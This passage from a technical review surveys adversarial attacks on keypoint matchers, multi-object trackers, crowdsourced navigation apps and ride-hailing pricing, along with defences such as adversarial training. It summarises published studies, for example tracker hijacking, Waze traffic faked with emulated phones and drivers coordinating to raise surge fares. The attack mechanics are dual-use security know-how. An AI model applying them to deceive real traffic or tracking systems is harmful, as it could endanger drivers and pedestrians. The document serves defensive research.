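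The regulariser gave the best protection against the pixel and combined attacks but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 4 points. Training on moved keypoints improved accuracy on unaltered images and gave the best protection against attacks that move keypoints. The choice of defence depends on whether the defender expects attackers to alter only the image or also to mislead the keypoint detector.

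### Learned image matchers

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the system receives a list of keypoints for each image. Systems that build maps or locate cameras have to find the keypoints themselves, usually with a separate detector. A matcher such as SuperGlue or its faster successor, LightGlue, then matches them. An attacker can therefore target the detector, the features or the matcher.

Published attacks have concentrated on the earlier stages. *A survey on Kornia* (2020), about an open-source computer-vision library, demonstrates a targeted attack on a pipeline built around SIFT, a classic method for describing keypoints. The attack alters two images that don't match until the pipeline finds matches that fit a geometric transformation chosen by the attacker. The survey also mentions an earlier attack that placed noisy patches on the strongest keypoints to prevent correct matches.

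*Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor* (2024) attacks SuperPoint, a neural network that detects and describes keypoints and often supplies SuperGlue's input. The tests used nearest-neighbour matching and then discarded matches that didn't fit a common geometry. The paper leaves attacks on SuperGlue and LightGlue to future work and describes attacking both feature extraction and matching as likely to be difficult. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) also targets neural feature detectors, in systems that map their surroundings while tracking their own position.

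Researchers have also measured the errors that recent attacks cause in a camera's estimated position. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori put a patch at a vulnerable place in a simulated driving scene and moved its content in a fixed direction, which led feature-based software to misjudge the vehicle's motion. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack Disrupting Pose Estimation with Multi Fold Radial Symmetry* (2025) uses symmetric background textures, whose repeated segments give many points nearly the same appearance. Such an attack may exploit the same weakness as moving graph nodes into dense regions.

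No direct attack on SuperGlue or LightGlue seems to have appeared by October 2026. That is weak evidence of safety, since SuperGlue's Sinkhorn layer gives a white-box attacker true gradients. *FlexGlue* (2026) points out that learned matchers train only on pairs of images that show some of the same scene, which may give attackers another opening. An attacker who wants false matches between unrelated places would be giving the matcher a kind of input it was never trained on, though *FlexGlue* addresses ordinary ambiguity between places rather than attacks.

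### Features or solver

Some attacks leave the solver with too little information to identify the correct match. If an attacked account has exactly the same scores as nine others, swapping partners among the ten doesn't change the total. An exact solver, a Sinkhorn layer and greedy pairing then each have only a one-in-ten chance of finding the correct partner. A defender has to change the features or the training to make the accounts distinguishable again.

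Zhang and colleagues' results don't show how often the lookalikes are that close. Their matchers choose the pairs with the smallest distances instead of running an exact assignment solver. When an attacked node is only slightly closer to a wrong partner than to the correct one, an exact solver might still match it correctly because it also accounts for the other nodes' matches, as happened when A2 rose to 0.9.

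Ren and colleagues tested the effects of edge scores and node scores separately by giving NGMv2 one kind from the attacked images and the other from the originals. Under a single-step pixel attack, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 40.4% when only the edge scores came from attacked images, to 56.1% when only the node scores did, and to 37.0% when both did. Ren and colleagues think the edge scores matter more because they have a greater influence on the graph neural network that does the matching. If so, the damage depends on both the features and how the matching stage uses them.

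Tests with random changes also suggest that the matching stage matters. DGMC, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues attacked, makes a first guess from node features and then revises it until neighbouring nodes agree. In *Deep Graph Matching Consensus* (2020), which introduced the method, the revised matching stayed accurate with up to 50% more nodes in one graph, while the first guess alone did badly. The revision did not consistently protect against edges chosen by an attacker. On the internet-routing graphs, DGMC's error rose by 20 points, more than the error of either of the other two matchers.

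*Ensemble Quadratic Assignment Network for Graph Matching* (2024) found that FGM, a classical optimisation method, stayed stable as feature noise increased, while DGMC was very sensitive to it. When outliers (extra points with no match) were added, FGM deteriorated and DGMC stayed stable. But the two methods computed their scores differently, so the comparison can't isolate the solver's effect.

A cleaner experiment would save the score matrix before and after an attack, then run an exact assignment solver, a Sinkhorn layer and greedy pairing on both copies. If all three lost about the same accuracy, the features would be the likely cause. If the losses differed, the pairing method would account for part of the loss. The experiment could also count the mismatched points whose correct match still has the highest score in both its row and its column. In the first attack on the 3-by-3 matrix,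 B2 and C3 meet this condition, so two of the three errors are displacements rather than failures of the features at those points.

Each pairing method would also need its own attack, because an image altered to defeat a Sinkhorn layer may not affect greedy pairing. The attacker could shrink the score gap between two pairings for the exact solver, use true gradients for the Sinkhorn layer, and raise the score of one wrong pair so that greedy pairing picks it.

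A computer could test the quadratic problem exactly for many of these images by checking every possible pairing. Most of the image pairs that Ren and colleagues show have between 5 and 10 keypoints, and even 10 points allow only about 3.6 million pairings. For learned image matchers, testers could keep the matcher and change the features. *Understanding and Optimizing Attention-Based Sparse Matching for Diverse Local Features* (2026) describes a matcher that works with new keypoint detectors without retraining from scratch, so testers could run the same attack against several detectors.

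## Attacks on trackers that assign detections to objects

A tracker solves a new matching problem for every frame of a video, whereas a keypoint matcher compares one pair of images. Each of the tracker's answers changes the costs in its next problem, so one wrong pairing can cause errors after the attack has ended.

Driving systems use trackers to predict where nearby cars and people will go, and surveillance systems use them to follow one person through a crowd. Most trackers use a method called tracking by detection. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version. A detector draws a box around each object in a new frame. A Kalman filter, which estimates each track's position and velocity, predicts where that track's box should now be. The Hungarian algorithm pairs predictions with detections, and the tracker rejects any pair that is too far apart.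 The filter then moves each matched track to a weighted average of its prediction and its detection. An unmatched detection becomes a new track only after several matches in a row, and the tracker deletes a track that goes unmatched for a set number of frames.

The position cost usually depends on the overlap ratio, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many trackers add an appearance cost, the distance between features that a network computes from the pixels in each box.

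*Beyond the Survey* (Ma, Hu et al., 2026) compared trackers from 2016 to 2025 and found that tracking by detection is still the dominant approach. In its tests, better detectors improved results by more than 10%, while better methods of assigning detections to objects added less than 5%. The tests did not include an attacker, who may still prefer to target the assignment step because a missed detection does little harm if the object keeps its track.

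### How one wrong pairing outlasts the attack

Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stays still in the image, and the tracker rejects pairs with an overlap ratio below 0.3. In one frame, an attacker makes the detector miss the car and report a box of the same size 50 pixels to the right. The overlap ratio is 50/150, or 0.33, so the solver pairs the false box with the car's track. If the filter adds 80% of the 50-pixel difference to the track's position and 50% to its velocity, the track shifts 40 pixels to the right and moves at 25 pixels per frame.

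The attack then stops, and the detector reports the car in its true position. But the filter predicts a position 65 pixels to the right, where the ratio is only 35/165, or 0.21, so the tracker rejects the pair. The old track drifts on uncorrected, to 90 and then 115 pixels to the right. The real car has no track until it has been in view long enough to start a new one.

A different filter might recover. If it added only 40% of the difference to the position and 20% to the velocity, it would predict a position of 30 pixels. The ratio would be 0.54, so the true box would pair with the old track and pull it back.

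### Hijacking a track in a few frames

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019; presented at ICLR 2020) introduced this attack as tracker hijacking. It targets a typical camera system for self-driving cars, with the YOLOv3 detector, a Kalman filter and the Hungarian algorithm. The attacker knows the detector's weights and the tracker's state, and alters a small area on the back of a vehicle in the video. This hides the true box and creates a false one, shifted as far as possible while the solver still pairs it with the old track.

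Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 driving clips, which they picked by hand from 100 random ones. In half of the clips, the attacker tried to make a parked car's track drift into the road. In the other half, the attacker tried to make the track of the car ahead drift out of the way. An attack succeeded if the target's true box no longer matched any existing track once the attack stopped.

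On average, the attacker had to alter two or three frames in a row. With three altered frames, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most about 25% for an attack that only hid the vehicle from the detector. Altering a single frame was enough in 50% of cases when the filter assumed noisier detections and so gave them less weight, and in 30% when it assumed less noise. This is the opposite of what the simple example suggests.

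Hiding an object from the detector works badly because the tracker keeps a track for a set number of frames after it stops matching a detection. Jia and colleagues used a recommended setting of 60 frames, or two seconds of video, so an attack on the detector alone must succeed in 60 consecutive frames to guarantee removing the object. Such an attack sometimes succeeded sooner because the car carrying the camera turned while the object was hidden, and the tracker's predicted position no longer matched the object when it reappeared.

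After a hijacking, the false track can also last for two seconds, but the tracker gives the real vehicle a new track after only six frames, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres. So a phantom car cutting in is probably more dangerous than a real car briefly missing from the tracker's output. Jia and colleagues warn that the attack could cause emergency stops and rear-end crashes, but they tested it on recorded video, so no vehicle reacted to the false tracks.

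*F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) hides an object's true box and surrounds its position with several false ones, which start new tracks. When the true box returns, the solver may pair it with one of these tracks, giving the object a new identity.

### Swapping identities through appearance

An attacker can also make a tracker swap two objects' identities, which is harmful even when the total matching cost hardly changes. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) alters the video when two pedestrians' paths cross, changing both their boxes and their appearance features. It targets two widely used trackers, FairMOT and ByteTrack.

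*BankTweak* (2025), by Shin, Kang and colleagues, attacks trackers without moving the detected boxes. It targets trackers that store each object's recent features in a bank and pair objects in two rounds, first by comparing new features with the banks and then by matching any remaining objects by position. The attacker knows the weights of the detector and the feature network and can alter five frames in a row, for example by intercepting a camera's video on its way to a server.

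Take two people, A and B, and two invented appearances, X and Y, that resemble neither of them. The attack gives them these features:

| Frame | A's features resemble | B's features resemble | How the tracker pairs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Both correctly, by position |
| 2 | B | Y | B correctly by appearance, A correctly by position |
| 3 | X | A | A correctly by appearance, B correctly by position |
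| 4 | Y | B (unaltered) | Swapped, by appearance |
| 5 | A (unaltered) | X | Swapped, by appearance |

The first three frames change no identities, but they put features of each person into the other's bank. In frame 4, B is 0.02 from B's bank and 0.07 from A's, while A, disguised as Y, is 0.9 from A's bank and 0.07 from B's. The correct pairing has a total distance of 0.02 + 0.9 = 0.92 and the swapped pairing 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14, so the solver swaps them. After frame 5, both banks contain genuine features of both people. The distances are then tied, and the swap persists because the tracker favours the most recent features.

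The attack corrupts the stored features, and the Hungarian algorithm correctly finds the lowest total for the costs it receives. Shin and colleagues nevertheless call this a vulnerability in the algorithm. Greedy pairing would resist this change, because it would first pair B with B's own bank at 0.02. That would leave A with a distance of 0.9, too large for an appearance match, and the position round would then pair A correctly. An attacker could probably design other changes that work against a greedy tracker.

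The experiments used 30-frame segments from two standard collections of pedestrian videos, MOT17 and the more crowded MOT20. They measured IDF1, a score out of 100 for how consistently a tracker keeps the right identities, excluding the attacked frames. On MOT17, BankTweak lowered DeepSORT's score from 79.8 to 58.0, while hijacking lowered it to 75.4 and the F&F attack to 72.0. StrongSORT's score fell from 75.4 to 61.8 under BankTweak and to 74.3 under each of the other two attacks. Without the swaps in frames 4 and 5, DeepSORT lost only about 2 points.

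These comparisons favour BankTweak because the trackers accepted matches at any distance from the predicted position. That setting weakens attacks that move boxes and helps BankTweak by making more pairs of people eligible for a swap. Each segment ends 11 frames after the attack, so the scores show that the swaps last that long, but not whether they last longer.

### Confusing a tracker by moving

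*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who moves near another person so that the filter's predictions fit the two people better when the solver swaps their identities. The attacker doesn't alter the video or fool the detector, so every detection can be accurate and the attack works through the assignment alone.

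In the CARLA driving simulator, a computer controlled the attacker's movement using full knowledge of SORT, a basic tracker without appearance features. It succeeded in all 100 trials in each of three settings. Wang and colleagues then ran the same movements through five other trackers. They also filmed people trying simpler versions from memory, without computer guidance or access to the tracker's output. These are the success rates for a surveillance camera, with the rate of similar errors without an attack in brackets:

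| Tracker | Simulation | Rooftop, similar clothes | Rooftop, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The last three trackers in the table compare appearance as well as position. Comparing appearance helped little in the simulation because the attacker and the target looked identical. The simulation also supplied perfect bounding boxes, whereas on the rooftop one person often blocked the camera's view of the other. StrongSORT's zeros are encouraging, but they come from trials in which people followed a rule of thumb. The computer-controlled attacker fooled it in 84% of trials.

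For the driving tests, Wang and colleagues put a camera on the front of a car in an empty car park and analysed the recordings later. When people in similar clothes crossed in front of the car, the attack succeeded 30% to 37.5% of the time on every tracker except StrongSORT. Without an attack, those trackers made errors 10% to 16% of the time. StrongSORT made no errors in the crossing test, but the attack succeeded against it 15% of the time when people walked parallel to the car.

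These tests show that real cameras and people can produce the error, but not how often it would cause crashes on the road. The car in the car park recorded video without responding to the tracker, and the simulated car either stood still or drove at a constant 20 km/h. Measuring the danger would require a vehicle whose planner uses the false tracks, with its other sensors and emergency braking active.

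Wang and colleagues also discuss AttrackZone, a 2022 attack that used projected images to move a tracker's box away from its target. The attack worked in the physical world but needed darkness, and it targeted trackers that follow only one object. Those trackers don't have to divide detections among several tracks, so the attack doesn't show that an assignment solver would fail.

### Trackers that learn the pairing

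Some newer trackers replace the separate matching step with a transformer network. For each object, the network carries a list of numbers, called a query, from frame to frame and uses it to find the object again. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used full access to the weights of five such trackers, published between 2022 and 2025, to attack them. Their flooding attack creates convincing false tracks that use up the limited number of queries. Their memory attack makes an object's query unlike its previous one, so the network can't connect the two.

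Each change lasted one frame. The scores below are for MOT20 and use HOTA, a measure out of 100 that combines finding objects with keeping their identities. Daedalus is an older attack that floods the detector with false boxes and ignores the tracker:

| Tracker | No attack | Daedalus | Hijacking | F&F | Flooding | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1 | 42.1 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.6 | 40.4 |
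| MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 29.6 | 56.7 |
| MeMOTR | 69.6 | 62.5 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| Samba | 62.5 | 59.9 | 54.7 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| CO-MOT | 64.3 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 33.4 | 49.3 |

Hijacking and F&F, both designed for older trackers, were ineffective against MOTRv2, but F&F lowered MeMOTR's score by 25 points. Bouzidi and colleagues' conclusion that attacks designed for older trackers are ineffective against these newer ones is therefore too broad. Daedalus did about as much damage as the new flooding attack on MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, so most of the flooding attack's damage there may come from false detections rather than anything specific to tracking. The memory attack on MeMOTR is better evidence of a weakness in how the tracker links frames. Errors can last in these trackers too. In one example, MeMOTR lost every track after a single flooded frame and didn't start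 new ones until 15 frames later.

An attacker without the target tracker's weights can compute the changes on another tracker, but they work best when the two have similar designs. With three altered frames on MOT17, flooding computed on MOTRv2 lowered CO-MOT's score from 58.2 to 44.8 but MeMOTR's only from 67.4 to 60.1. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated interference with the camera itself, which lowered scores on every tracker, but they didn't test it on real hardware.

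### Defences

The simplest defence is to accept matches farther from the predicted position, so that an object can rejoin its old track after a hijacking. Shin and colleagues found that this reduces accuracy only slightly on normal video and, in some cases, greatly weakens hijacking and F&F. But on the crowded MOT20 videos, DeepSORT's score still fell from 85.8 to 72.9 under hijacking and to 66.0 under F&F, even with the distance limit removed.

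Relaxing the limit only partly may not help against an attacker who knows about the change. In the example with the car, lowering the minimum overlap ratio from 0.3 to 0.2 would let the track recover from the 50-pixel shift. But the attacker could then shift the false box by 66 pixels. The filter would predict a position about 86 pixels from the true box, where the overlap ratio is 0.08, and the tracker would again reject it.

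Matching detections to objects in several rounds makes trackers more accurate in ordinary use, but there is only weak evidence that it protects them from attacks. ByteTrack, which tries to match low-confidence detections in a second round, resisted some simulated movement attacks better than other trackers did. Attacks in which people crossed in front of the car succeeded against it 45% of the time. On the rooftop, it did no better than SORT when people wore similar clothes. The BankTweak attack depends on a second round, because matching by position lets the altered features into the banks.

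Filtering the video before tracking worked well in some of Bouzidi and colleagues' tests. Adding random noise raised MeMOTR's score on MOT17 under the flooding attack from 41.4 to 63.4, close to its normal 67.4. Under the memory attack, the score reached only 57.0, and MOTR barely improved under either attack. The attacks did not account for the filters, so an attacker who did might do more damage.

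Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth from lidar or a second camera, because two people whose boxes overlap in an image may be metres apart. Weng and colleagues' tracker uses only lidar and processes more than 200 frames per second on a standard driving dataset, so a system could compare lidar tracks with camera tracks. Neither group tested either approach against an attack. Wang and colleagues also propose motion models that allow sudden changes of speed, but warn that tuning a tracker for unusual movement could cause more errors in normal traffic.

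Other researchers have proposed checking whether an object's boxes move consistently over time. Wang and colleagues expect that this could expose the scattered false boxes of F&F. The check would be less useful against BankTweak, which leaves the boxes in place. It could also raise false alarms if it treated every abrupt movement as an attack, because pedestrians sometimes stop or turn suddenly.

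## Manipulation of navigation and ride-hailing services in use

Navigation and ride-hailing services estimate traffic and demand from data sent by users' phones, then use the estimates to choose routes, set prices and match drivers with passengers. Anyone with a phone can therefore influence these estimates. Researchers, an artist and groups of drivers have changed what live services displayed or charged. Outsiders can see a road turn red on the map or a fare rise, but they have to infer the solver's role in each case because the companies don't publish their algorithms.

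### Simulated cars in Waze

Waze, a navigation app, estimates traffic speeds from its users' GPS positions and lets them report accidents and road closures. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested whether they could feed it false data by running the app on phone emulators with invented positions. A single emulator could place a false accident, hazard or closure at all of the more than 50 locations they tried. Each false report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row reported that nothing was there.

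On an empty road, one slow simulated car was enough to make Waze report false congestion. Waze marked a 65 mph highway as congested when the estimated speed fell below 40 mph, and a 25 mph residential street when it fell below 15 mph. The attack also worked with a single simulated car on 18 other roads in the United States and Canada.

On a busier road, false cars have to outvote real ones. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same point and worked out a formula that predicted the speed Waze displayed:

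displayed speed = (M·max(Nₛ, N_f) + A·min(Nₛ, N_f)) / (Nₛ + N_f)

Here Nₛ and N_f are the numbers of slow and fast cars, M is the speed of the larger group and A is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose real cars drive at 65 mph and false ones at 10. With one false car and two real ones, the formula gives 59 mph, and the road looks clear. With two false cars and one real one, it gives 16 mph. A plain average would give 47 and 28 mph in these two cases. The formula resists a minority of false cars better than an average does, but once the attacker has a majority, real drivers have very little effect on the result.

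Waze rerouted around congestion only when the detour's estimated time was shorter. If Waze calculates a road's travel time from the displayed speed, a two-mile stretch takes just under two minutes at 65 mph and about seven and a half at 16 mph. Waze would then choose a detour that normally adds four minutes, but not one that adds seven. An exact shortest-path algorithm would do the same when the weight of one edge rises. The paper shows Waze switching a trip to a detour after a false jam, but the researchers saw only the route, not how Waze computed it.

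A laptop could run only ten emulators because they use a lot of memory, so Wang and colleagues worked out which messages the app sends and wrote scripts to send the same ones. One server then simulated 1,000 cars driving along a Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour. A false jam appeared after five minutes and lasted until the test ended, even though all the cars shared one internet address. False accidents and construction sites spread to Google Maps within about two minutes, but false jams did not.

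To protect the public, the team chose remote roads in the early hours, scanned for real users and stopped two tests when someone came near. The team therefore also simulated the fast cars whose data was outweighed by data from the false ones, and the tests can't show how many drivers an attack would divert or how much time they would lose.

The story reached the press in April 2016. According to Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack*, Waze said it had added safeguards within 24 hours to stop simulated cars from affecting the system. It also said nobody had done this in real conditions without the participants' knowledge. Ben Zhao, who led the research, told Splinter that Waze had encoded the app's messages, which stopped his team's scripts but not emulators. The researchers later decoded the messages within a day and found the attack still worked. These tests are about ten years old,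 so they don't show how Waze would respond in 2026.

### A cart of phones in Berlin

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart full of phones moving through Berlin while the streets on Google Maps turned from green to red. In Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), he said that he had borrowed or rented 99 phones, each with its own SIM card and Google account, and put them all into navigation mode. He staged the work in a single day without a rehearsal and kept the date secret to protect the accounts. The phones were actually moving slowly along the street, so Google Maps' only error was treating them as traffic.

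The effect was fragile. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, citing Weckert's interview with a German newspaper, reports that nothing happened when the cart stood still and that he often had to pull it up and down the same street. When a car using Google Maps drove past, the map showed the street as normal again.

That last detail suggests that Google Maps combined speeds differently from Waze. Under the formula for Waze, 99 phones at walking pace would have outweighed one passing car. Google may give more weight to fast vehicles. This would make sense because one car at normal speed is good evidence that a road is open, whereas slow phones may belong to pedestrians.

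Weckert says in his description of the work that it sent cars onto other routes, and the Japan Media Arts Festival's award page, *Google Maps Hacks*, repeats this. Neither account gives a number of diverted drivers or shows a route before and after, and the evidence covers only the street's colour on the map. The claim is still plausible, since Google Maps routes around congestion. Any drivers it diverted would no longer pass the cart, so their movement would not correct the map.

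Some early reports warned that the video might be fake, but Google didn't dispute the video. The company told 9to5Google that it liked "creative uses" of its maps, and that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". A Google Maps engineer said publicly that he believed the trick was possible, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). The interview with Weckert mentions that someone else later created a jam with as few as 20 phones, but gives no details.

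### Telling false devices from real ones

An attacker can fake a traffic jam without owning the phones. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020), in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*, point out that a cheap radio transmitter can send false satellite signals to a crowd's phones, making them all report positions on a street in another city. They also describe the reverse attack, which makes a congested road look clear and draws more drivers into it. Both attacks change a road's weight in the graph, whereas the computed edge removals described earlier take roads out of it.

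Raponi and colleagues propose six countermeasures, one of which is to look for many phones that suddenly jump to a new place together. This should catch a crowd that appears to move from Rome to Manhattan in an instant. It wouldn't catch Weckert's cart, which moved continuously, or scripted cars that start out on the target road. Raponi and colleagues list advantages and drawbacks for the six countermeasures (for this one, the drawbacks are heavy computation and loss of privacy) but give no error rates.

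Wang and colleagues tested a defence that makes phones prove they have been near one another. The service tells one phone to broadcast a Wi-Fi network with a random name. A second phone reports the name back, which it can know only if it is within range. In tests with two cars driving at an average of 65 mph, the second phone read the name 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

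Each successful proof becomes an edge in a graph of phones. Simulated phones can't meet real ones, so the attacker has to carry some real phones around and link the simulated ones to them. The SybilRank algorithm then follows short random walks from a few trusted points, such as the Wi-Fi networks of known cafés, and ranks the devices they rarely reach as the most suspicious. The walks rarely reach the simulated phones because few edges lead to them.

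The team tested the ranking on a simulated graph of 10,000 real users. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen false device ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real user, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| False devices | Real phones the attacker carries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | AUC above 0.98 |
| 1,000 | At least 500 | Needed to bring the AUC down to 0.5 |
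| 100 | 1 | AUC of 0.99 |
| 50 | 1 | AUC of 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | AUC of 0.90 |

The defence makes large attacks much harder, but small groups are easier to hide. With 20 false devices among 10,000 real users and an AUC of 0.90, about 1,000 real users look more suspicious than the average false device, so a service would have to block many real users to block all 20. An attacker needs far fewer than 20 false cars on a quiet road.

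Wang and colleagues measured error rates by marking the most suspicious 10% of devices as false, and found the method highly accurate when the attacker carried fewer than 100 real phones. They chose that cutoff only for illustration, and a badly chosen one can mark many real users as false. With 1,000 false devices among 11,000, a 10% cutoff marks 1,100, including at least 100 of the 10,000 real users, or 1%, even if the ranking is perfect. In a service with 50 million users, 1% would be 500,000 people. These figures come from simulated encounters, and real Waze users may meet in different patterns.

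Proofs of proximity also wouldn't have stopped Weckert, because they verify a phone's reported location but not that the phone is in a car. His phones were real, and many were borrowed with their owners' accounts, so they could have had records of ordinary encounters. Research on fake devices has continued, for example in Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025), *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*.

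### Drivers who switch off together

Ride-hailing drivers can change prices without forging any data. In May 2019, the local television station WJLA reported in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. The report describes a car park with 120 to 150 waiting drivers. With no drivers available, the services added a surge fee, and the drivers switched their apps back on to collect it. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, reports that one driver claimed surges of $10, $12 and sometimes $19.

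These were legitimate users in their true locations, so a check for fake devices would not flag them. Lyft said it could remove drivers who tampered with surge pricing. Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* reports that drivers claimed the practice occurred across the country, while Uber said it wasn't widespread and that the company had safeguards elsewhere. Maria Figueroa, a labour researcher at Cornell University, told Salon (2019) that deliberate manipulation was possible but hard to prove.

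Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, explain the drivers' incentives with a game between two drivers. Suppose there are 1.5 customers on average, the normal fare is $10, and the surge is $4 with one driver offline and $12 with both offline. A driver who stays online while the other is offline is sure of a customer. One who goes offline alone gets only what demand is left, and two drivers who make the same choice share the customers equally. Their expected earnings are:

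| | Other driver stays online | Other driver goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $7.50 | $14.00 |
| Go offline | $7.00 | $16.50 |

Neither driver gains by going offline alone, but both earn more than twice as much if they go offline together, so the drivers at the airport had to agree on a time. With 1.8 customers and the same pricing rule, the surge is higher when one driver is offline, and a driver gains by going offline whatever the other does. If higher fares put customers off, going offline becomes riskier.

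Schröder and colleagues looked for the pattern in about 28 million Uber price estimates, which they recorded in May and June 2019 on 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National, the surge fee rose and fell repeatedly in the evening, although trip times were steady. The surges didn't clearly correlate with the number of seats on arriving planes, which suggests that changes in demand didn't cause them. But the lack of a clear correlation also fits poorly with one driver's claim that all the drivers switched off their apps five minutes before a plane landed.

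The researchers found similar price patterns in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove manipulation in those cities, though they consider it likely. Prices might also swing without any agreement among drivers, if they rush towards a surge and leave when it ends. Uber doesn't publish how many drivers are online, so prices alone aren't enough to tell whether drivers coordinated.

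The reports contain even less about the matching algorithm. Pairing drivers with passengers is a form of assignment problem, and a driver who goes offline is removed from it. But the evidence covers fares, not which driver got which passenger, so it can't show whether the pairings got worse. Forged data could reach ride-hailing services too. Wang and colleagues wrote a script that sent false GPS positions to Uber, and said that many devices simulated this way could track drivers over a large area. They didn't report using the script to change prices or matches.

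Schröder and colleagues suggest reducing drivers' incentive to go offline by offering shared rides or better public transport. They argue that capping the surge fee, as was done after the first reports from Reagan National, isn't effective and could even backfire where customers are very sensitive to price. In the example with 1.5 customers, a $5 cap would work because two drivers who went offline together would each expect $11.25, while either could get $14 by staying online instead. With 1.8 customers, however, one driver would still gain by going offline while the other stayed online.

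## Robust training and robust decision rules

Repairing an ill-conditioned matrix, reweighting suspect training records and training a neural solver on altered problems each suit one kind of attack. Two more general approaches try to keep decisions good when an attacker alters the inputs of a trained system. One trains the predictor on attacked inputs, and the other changes the solver's problem to allow for errors in the predicted costs.

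### Adversarial training of the whole pipeline

In adversarial training, a program searches for the most harmful small change to each training input, then updates the weights to do better on the changed input. When the system ends in a solver, the harm is the true cost of the decision, so the aim is to

choose weights w to minimise Σᵢ max cᵢ·x*(m(zᵢ + δᵢ; w)),

where each maximum is over changes δᵢ with no entry larger than ε. The cost of the best decision doesn't depend on the weights, so minimising regret instead would give the same result.

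In *E2E-AT*, Xu, Wang and Teng (2024) applied this idea to power stations. A network forecasts demand from weather data, one quadratic program sets the generators' output, and another corrects it once the real demand is known. Unmet demand costs far more than surplus power. The training also covers numbers in the optimisation problem that the network doesn't predict and that may change later. In the experiment, these are the susceptances of the transmission lines (roughly, how readily each line carries power).

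The search for a harmful change takes seven steps of projected gradient descent. Each step requires running the solver, so a straightforward version would solve the programs eight times as often as ordinary training. Xu and colleagues avoid this by using each gradient both to change the input and to update the weights, and by making a seventh as many passes through the data. The total number of solves is then the same as in ordinary training.

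They tested the trained networks with gradient attacks from three random starting points and kept the most costly result. The weather inputs run from 0 to 1, and these are the costs under the largest attacks:

| Training | No attack | Inputs changed by 0.03 | Lines changed by 15% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision-focused | 202 | 1,792 | 3,468 | 5,214 |
| Input attacks, squared error | 437 | 1,126 | 3,882 | 4,624 |
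| Input attacks, decision cost | 239 | 1,022 | 3,221 | 4,507 |
| Line changes, decision cost | 214 | 1,435 | 453 | 1,502 |
| Both, decision cost | 239 | 978 | 508 | 1,054 |

The last row gives ordinary and attacked examples equal weight, while the two rows above it use attacked examples only. (The paper's formula and its results label these settings in opposite ways, but the results fit this reading.)

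Training against both kinds of change cut the cost of the combined attack by 80% but raised the cost without an attack by 19%. The system was still far from safe, since changing the weather inputs by 0.03 made its decisions cost about four times as much as they did without an attack.

Adversarial training on squared error more than doubled the ordinary cost. Part of that increase may come from squared error itself, which penalizes a shortage as much as an equal surplus. The comparison can't separate the two effects because it has no network trained on squared error without attacks. Mixing ordinary and attacked examples had no consistent effect. It lowered the cost under the largest input attack from 1,226 to 978 when training covered both kinds of change, but raised it from 1,022 to 1,435 when training covered inputs alone. The results don't show how much costs vary between training runs,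 so these differences could be due to chance.

Testing the ordinary network only against random changes would have made it look much safer. Changing the lines at random by up to 15% raised its cost to 656, less than a fifth of its cost under the gradient attack.

Xu and colleagues also computed the worst possible input change exactly for 15 test cases. In a network with ReLU activations, the output is a linear function of the input once the active units are known. Similarly, a quadratic program's solution obeys linear conditions once the tight constraints are known. Using a 0-1 variable for each unit and constraint turns the whole attack into a mixed-integer linear program, which Gurobi can solve. The exact attacks did more damage than those found with 30 gradient steps, so the gradient results understate the worst case. Adversarial training still reduced the damage under the exact attack.

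The exact method should also work for a shortest path or an assignment, because the conditions for an optimal solution have the same form. The adversarial training is harder to transfer. In these power-system problems, the decision usually changes smoothly with the forecast, so the attack can use the true gradient. A shortest-path layer needs a surrogate gradient. If that gradient is zero, as it is in blackbox differentiation when the route is already correct, adversarial training becomes ordinary training. An attack that shrinks the predicted gap to a competing route would avoid this.

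### Losses for noisy data and rare bad cases

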